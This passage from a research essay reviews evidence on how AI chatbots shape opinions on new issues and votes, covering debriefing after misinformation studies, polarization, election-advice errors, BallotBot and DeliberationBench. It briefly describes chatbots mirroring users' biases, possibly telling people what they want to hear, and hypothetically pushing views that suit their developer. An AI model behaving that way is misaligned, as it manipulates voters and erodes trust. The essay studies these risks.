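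Researchers who want to protect the most persuadable people can't identify them by political identity, conservatism, religiosity, race or age, because none of these reliably predicted how much the models persuaded someone. The models were more persuasive with people who trusted AI more, and less persuasive with frequent AI users and, to a lesser extent, more educated people.

### Harms that don't depend on the claim

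In the first study, trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale among people who had heard the case for the theory, and by 0.37 among those who had heard the case against it. It isn't clear that being misled raises trust more, because an analysis that pooled all four studies reports slightly higher trust after the case against. There was also no control group, so any absorbing conversation with a chatbot might have had the same effect. If so, a conversation about a trivial claim, such as one about street lamps, could raise trust as much as one about a conspiracy.

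This harm is probably small for a single conversation. For each additional standard deviation of trust in AI, the gap between the effects of arguing for and against a theory was 5.4 points wider. Trust rose by about 0.33 standard deviations after the misleading conversation, so if trust makes people easier to persuade, the gap would widen by about 1.8 points (0.33 × 5.4) the next time. The debriefing might then reduce trust by revealing that the AI had used false information. Costello and colleagues don't report trust after the correction, so its final level is unknown.

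People may also resent being deceived. Greene, de Saint Laurent and colleagues (2022) warn in *Best practices for ethical conduct of misinformation research* that deception can damage participants' view of researchers and of science in general. Invented claims are often worse than real ones in this respect because the researcher usually has to deceive every participant, while an experiment on whether to keep the penny can be run without deception.

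A good explanation seems to repair some of this damage. In the experiment with 896 Americans, both kinds of debriefing reduced people's feeling that the researchers had manipulated them. *Conducting ethical misinformation research* (Murphy and Greene, 2023) also recommends talking to participants to learn how they see such studies, and balancing deception against informed consent. Costello and colleagues told people beforehand that they would be talking to an AI and that some of the information might be inaccurate. Their model still misled people, so these warnings don't make an experiment useless.

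### Current advice on debriefing

Greene and colleagues recommend using fictional or low-risk material where the research question allows it, and debriefing participants in detail when a study uses misinformation that could affect real beliefs. They reviewed 346 papers that exposed people to such misinformation. Only 27 percent reported any debriefing, and only one paper reported checking whether it had worked. Debriefing was more common than the papers reported. Among the authors who answered a survey, 73 percent said they had debriefed participants, but only 38 percent had mentioned it in their papers.

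Their main recommendations are practical:

- List every false statement the participant saw, explain why each one is false, and leave out any that the participant didn't see.
- Explain why the study needed the misinformation and what effects it might have.
- Test whether participants have understood, for example with a multiple-choice question.
- Let participants withdraw their data once they know about the deception.
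- Make sure that people who leave early also receive the debriefing.

AI conversations make the first recommendation harder to follow, because a model may tell each person something different. A standard debriefing sheet would leave out some false statements and introduce others that the participant never heard. The conspiracy studies dealt with this by having the second model work from the transcript. Akbulut and colleagues' mandatory quiz tests whether people have understood, but someone can answer correctly that a fund is fictitious and still want to buy one like it.

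Invented products would also allow a better test of debriefing, because researchers could delay it for some participants, which would be hard to justify with a claim about vaccines. They could debrief a random half of participants immediately and the other half two weeks later, and ask everyone just before the second debriefing about the invented product and real products like it. Comparing the people still waiting with a control group that had read only a neutral description would show how much persuasion remains without debriefing. Comparing them with the people already debriefed would show how much debriefing removes. The product should be something harmless, like an umbrella rather than a sleeping tablet, because some participants might buy a real one before they are debriefed.

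## Opinion formation on new issues as a real-world stake

A voter who asks a chatbot about an obscure ballot measure the night before an election may hold an opinion as new as an experiment participant's opinion of an invented fund. The voter then casts a ballot that counts as much as anyone else's, without the debriefing that researchers can give participants.

This suggests that influence over unformed opinions matters in its own right:

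1. People make many important decisions before they have a firm view. Voters decide on measures they first read about that month, patients decide whether to take a new medicine, and legislators write rules for AI while much of the public has hardly thought about them.
2. In a vote, a weak opinion counts as much as a strong one.
3. Anyone who can shift weak opinions can therefore change the outcome without persuading a single person who already cares.

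If this is right, a study of emerging issues, such as Anthropic's, measures something that matters directly, even if its results don't predict anything about abortion. But the study also looks less harmless, because a researcher can't easily claim that a shift in opinion on regulating AI companions matters to society but not to the participants.

The best reply is that an experiment on a thousand participants won't change a law on which millions of people vote, while a popular chatbot might. Researchers can also have equal numbers of participants hear each side, as Lin and colleagues roughly did with the psychedelics measure, so that the experiment has little expected effect on the vote. Each participant may still leave with an opinion that depends on the side they were randomly assigned to hear.

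### First messages and later ones

Influence over opinion on a new issue matters more if the first message a person hears has a lasting advantage. In 2011 the political scientists James Druckman and Toby Bolsen published experiments on opinions about carbon nanotubes and genetically modified food. Facts influenced these opinions no more than people's values did, and arguments that cited facts were hardly more persuasive than arguments that didn't. Once people had formed a clear first opinion, they interpreted new facts in its favour.

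The first of these findings fits poorly with the AI experiments, in which facts mattered a great deal. This may be because a chatbot can supply dozens of facts and choose the ones that answer a particular person's doubts. The last finding is more worrying for new issues, because if people judge later evidence by their first opinion, whoever supplies that opinion also influences how they interpret the evidence.

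But other experiments suggest that the most recent message often has more influence. Dennis Chong and Druckman (2010) gave people competing arguments about the Patriot Act and about limits on urban growth. When people received both sides at once, the arguments roughly cancelled out. When days or weeks separated them, most people gave more weight to the recent one, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. But people who evaluated the arguments as they received them had more stable opinions and gave more weight to what they had heard first. In *Counter-Framing Effects*, which reports another experiment over time, Chong and Druckman likewise found that people motivated to form a strong opinion from the first argument tended to defend that opinion against the opposing argument.

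A conversation with a chatbot might put more people in that second group, because they have to say what they think of its arguments when they spend ten minutes replying to it, whereas they can skim a leaflet and forget it. If so, early conversations would leave more durable opinions than early leaflets. Researchers could test this by having some people talk to a chatbot and others read the same arguments, then having a second model argue the other side two weeks later and comparing how much each group's opinions change.

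Evidence from real campaigns also suggests that influence is greatest where opinions are least settled. A 2018 article by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on campaign contact, such as doorstep visits and mailings. Their best estimate was that contact had no effect, on average, on which candidate people chose in a general election. Campaigns that reached voters long before the election could persuade them, but the effect had usually disappeared by election day. Contact did have an effect in primaries and on ballot measures, where voters can't choose by party label.

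These experiments are a better guide to real votes than most studies of persuasion, because people received the messages in their ordinary lives. But a doorstep visit is short and much the same for everyone. A chatbot that answers a voter's own questions could have an effect above zero in a general election. Lin and colleagues' finding of a small shift in opinion on the American presidential candidates suggests this.

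### How a neutral issue becomes a group marker

Early messages can also change what an issue means to people. Dan Kahan's main example is the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), a sexually transmitted virus that can cause cervical cancer. American regulators fast-tracked the first version and approved it in 2006 for girls and young women only. Its manufacturer, Merck, then campaigned for state laws that would require the vaccine for schoolgirls. Many parents therefore first heard of it from partisan news media, as part of a political fight about girls, sex and parental rights.

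Kahan contrasts this with the vaccine against hepatitis B, another sexually transmitted virus that can cause cancer. In the 1990s, health authorities recommended the vaccine for all children, and states added it to their school requirements with little controversy. Most parents learned about it from a doctor. Kahan believes the HPV vaccine could have had the same quiet reception if Merck had accepted a slower approval that also covered boys, and had not lobbied the states.

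This is plausible, but it rests on a comparison of two vaccines that differed in other ways. Doctors mostly gave the hepatitis B vaccine to babies, so parents had less reason to connect it with their children's sex lives. Kahan and his colleagues therefore ran an experiment with about 1,500 Americans, published in 2010. Balanced arguments about the HPV vaccine divided people with different cultural values. The division grew when each argument came from an expert who seemed to share the values of the people likely to agree with it, and it shrank when each expert argued the opposite side.

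In a 2017 article, Kahan, Kathleen Hall Jamieson and two colleagues tried to turn a neutral issue, the Zika virus, into a divisive one. Mosquitoes spread the virus, which can cause birth defects. Participants read one of three accounts. One dealt only with public health, one linked the spread of Zika to climate change, and one linked it to illegal immigration.

People with opposed cultural values reacted similarly to the neutral account of Zika. After the climate version, egalitarian communitarians were more alarmed than hierarchical individualists, and after the immigration version the reverse was true. Neither group was already committed to a view of Zika, so each seems to have reacted according to its existing commitments on climate or immigration. Identity-protective cognition could spread in this way to a subject that nobody had previously cared about.

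The experiment measured reactions right after a single text, so it doesn't show that the division would have lasted, but it points to an effect that most AI persuasion experiments would miss. If a chatbot mentions climate change while explaining a new virus, and concern rises by 5 points in one group and falls by 5 points in another equal-sized group, the average shift is zero even though a 10-point gap has opened between them. Even a neutral model can have a similar effect, as one did when it explained covenant marriage to Republicans and Democrats.

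AI policy could be at this stage now. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a September 2026 poll of 2,140 American adults. Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans gave high priority to keeping AI under human control and to protecting workers. When asked which party would handle AI better, 23 percent chose the Democrats, 21 percent chose the Republicans, and 39 percent trusted neither. But 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly, and the parties differed more on environmental harm and competition with other countries. A researcher who picks AI rules as a non-polarized target this year may find them polarized next year.

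### Asking a chatbot how to vote

In June 2026, a Pew Research Center survey cited in States United's *AI and Elections* found that about half of American adults use chatbots, up from a third in 2024. But in the September poll, only 21 percent of adults had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue before the midterms, and only 10 percent to decide whom to vote for.

As a rough illustration, suppose 20 percent of voters on a ballot measure have no firm view, a fifth of those voters ask a chatbot, and it moves one in ten of those who ask from "no" to "yes". That is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.4 percent of all votes. Each switch moves a vote from one side to the other, so the margin changes by 0.8 points, enough to decide only a very close contest. If every voter without a firm view asked, the margin would change by 4 points.

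The people who do ask a chatbot how to vote often have firm values but no view of the particular choice. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘Who should I vote for?’* (2026) describes a Democrat in California who faced 61 candidates for governor. He gave Claude his ballot, asked which candidate best matched his values, and finished in under half an hour. A self-described libertarian in Georgia had ChatGPT pick the most libertarian candidate in a Republican primary, and felt lazy for not doing more. Both men kept the convictions they already had, and the chatbot influenced which candidate they matched to those convictions. An experiment on a low-involvement issue comes much closer to this than one on abortion does.

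David Rand, whose conspiracy experiments appear above, used AI in the same way before a school board election, and friends who followed local politics agreed with his choices. He warned that chatbots tend to mirror their users' biases. Yamil Velez thought chatbots probably favour candidates who get more local press and social media coverage, but he asked what the alternative was, since few voters will spend hours on research.

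Chatbots also get basic facts wrong, and a person who is new to a subject is unlikely to notice. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, examined more than 150,000 answers from seven AI services about 63 close races. In an October sample, 13.9 percent of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9 percent could have made someone miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) reports that 12 percent of answers to general English prompts could mislead voters. Two answers from Meta's Muse Spark gave the date of election day as 4 November, one day late.

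These errors concern facts about procedure, so they are weak evidence about persuasion. The way a person asks a question may matter more to persuasion. When the questions repeated attacks on a candidate, reference sites such as Wikipedia fell from 18 to 4 percent of the sources that the services cited, while partisan outlets rose to only 8.3 percent. A voter whose first question comes from an attack advertisement will therefore get an answer based on different sources than a voter who asks what the candidate proposes.

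McQue (2026) reported on the same research for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The non-profit said it had found comparable results on the web version.

NPR also posed as a liberal, a conservative and an independent voter and asked five chatbots for advice on New York races, including little-known ones such as state comptroller. All five at first declined to recommend anyone. After two or three prompts, some of which mentioned that the voter was in a hurry, four of them gave lists of candidates to the liberal and the conservative, but none gave one to the independent. This was a small test in one state, but it fits the interviews, because the chatbots recommended candidates only to voters who already leaned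 left or right.

### BallotBot

In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher tested whether a chatbot leaves voters better informed about ballot measures. In October 2024 they recruited 1,463 California voters and assigned each to one of three measures on that November's ballot, which would raise the minimum wage, let cities expand rent control, or increase penalties for some drug and theft crimes. Only 57 percent knew about their measure beforehand.

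Half of the participants received the state's official voter guide, which covers each measure in four or five pages and includes arguments on both sides. The other half received BallotBot, a version of GPT-4o mini that drew its answers from the same guide. Everyone then answered five questions with their source open and earned 20 cents for each correct answer. Two questions were basic, with answers near the start of the guide, and three were in-depth. In the table, the BallotBot figures are the guide group's average plus the estimated effect of BallotBot.

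| Outcome | Voter guide | BallotBot |
|---|---|---|
| Basic questions answered correctly | 82.1% | 81.2% |
| In-depth questions answered correctly | 75.7% | 89.4% |
| Time per basic question | 53 seconds | 58 seconds |
| Time per in-depth question | 68 seconds | 61 seconds |
| Opened information on another measure afterwards | 6.8% | 11.6% |

All the differences were statistically reliable except the one on basic questions. BallotBot cut the error rate on in-depth questions from 24.3 to 10.6 percent, and its users were about half as likely to be highly confident in a wrong answer to those questions. This helps people who would otherwise vote on a guess, and it is some evidence against treating all influence on new issues as dangerous.

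The benefit was mostly in looking things up, though. Six days later, 1,169 of the participants answered three more questions without either source, and the two groups did equally well. A language model also rated the two groups' reasons for how they intended to vote as equally good. BallotBot users spent 80 percent longer on a question of their own choice, which Ash and colleagues count as greater engagement. But those users were no more likely to say that they had found the answer, so some of the extra time may have been spent typing and waiting.

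BallotBot had no clear effect on turnout or on how people voted, but it may still have had one. The study compared it with the guide, so any effect the two shared would not show up. The test was also too imprecise to rule out an effect large enough to decide a close vote. Only 913 people answered the survey after the election, and even if all of them had voted on their measure, the margin of error on the difference would have been about 6.5 percentage points either way.

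In the Massachusetts experiment, which found large shifts in opinion on psychedelics, the models had instructions to win people over to one side, while BallotBot had a balanced text and a question to answer. People's opinions were probably about equally weak in the two experiments, so the instructions may account for much of the difference in influence.

### A standard for good influence

If some influence over new opinions is welcome, researchers need a way to distinguish it from unwelcome influence without first agreeing on the right answer to every policy question. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes using deliberative polls, a method that the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organizers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issue in small groups and question competing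 experts, and then survey them again. The change in opinion is an estimate of how the public's views would shift if people had time to consider the issue.

The researchers took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. Thirty-four were about how chatbots should behave, and the rest were about taxes, benefits, energy and voting. Each of 4,088 Americans then talked to one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three quarters discussed the proposals on one topic, and a control group discussed travel. The models had no instructions to persuade anyone.

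For each proposal, the researchers compared the average change after the conversations with the average change in the deliberative poll. The two were positively associated on both sets of proposals, so talking to a model tended to raise support where deliberation had raised it. The control group showed no such association, but this is limited evidence because the group was a third of the size and its averages were noisier. The six models did not differ significantly overall in how they changed people's views.

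Individual answers changed by an average of 1.30 points out of 10 on the chatbot proposals and 0.94 on the others. The researchers didn't test this difference, but it fits the other evidence that people move more on newer issues. The figures count changes in either direction, so they include any inconsistency in people's answers. People whose opinions are closer to Converse's non-attitudes would score higher on this measure even if the model had no influence on them.

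On the policy proposals, the deliberative polls had narrowed the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican by 0.31 points, but the conversations left it about the same (+0.03). The overall spread of opinion grew slightly after the conversations, though not reliably more than in the control group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest, without a direct test, that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, which strangers in a discussion group are less inclined to do.

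The benchmark avoids the mistake of scoring a model as safer the less it changes anyone's mind. But agreement with a deliberative poll doesn't prove that a model's influence is good. Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt acknowledge in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* that a model could move people in the right direction with faulty or one-sided arguments, and that a different sample of citizens might have reached a different view after deliberating. They treat a low or negative correlation as a warning sign, but don't want developers to train models towards a high one.

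A correlation across dozens of proposals can also miss a few bad cases. A model might match the polls on energy and taxes but push people towards looser rules for chatbots, which would suit its developer. Hewitt and colleagues recommend examining each large difference, especially those that would benefit the developer.

The most serious limitation for new issues is that somebody has to hold a deliberative poll first. The researchers left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed in the few years since the last poll on it, and they expect many of the proposals they did use to go out of date. An issue that emerged last month has no poll. Organizers could quickly hold one on a coming ballot measure, but it would be expensive, and voters would already be asking chatbots about the measure while the poll's participants deliberated.

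### Will later debate correct the first opinion?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still doubt that early influence does much harm, since weak opinions should be as easy to correct as they were to create. Several findings above support this view. Competing arguments cancel out when people hear them together, the influence of older arguments fades, and the effects of early campaign contact mostly disappear by election day. Events can also correct opinions, since people who take a medicine that doesn't work will eventually be disappointed by it.

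Parties can also override a first opinion. *The Influence of Partisan Motivated Reasoning on Public Opinion* (Bolsen, Druckman and Cook, 2014) describes how an endorsement can lead citizens to support a policy they would otherwise oppose, or the reverse. If a chatbot has persuaded some Republicans to support a zoning reform and their party then opposes it, many of them will probably stop supporting it. This would not necessarily be a correction, since the party's position could be worse than the chatbot's.

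These forces need time and disagreement, which new issues don't always have. A voter who asks a chatbot on the eve of the election will vote before the effect can fade. A minor local measure may get no debate, no party endorsement and hardly any press coverage, so the chatbot's account could be the only one a voter hears. A second opinion from another chatbot may not help much if popular models move people in similar directions, as the six in the deliberation study did. People who thought hard about the first argument are also the most likely to defend it later.

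Later correction is therefore most plausible for issues that are debated publicly for a long time, such as national rules for AI, and least plausible for small decisions that people make once and soon, which researchers also study least.
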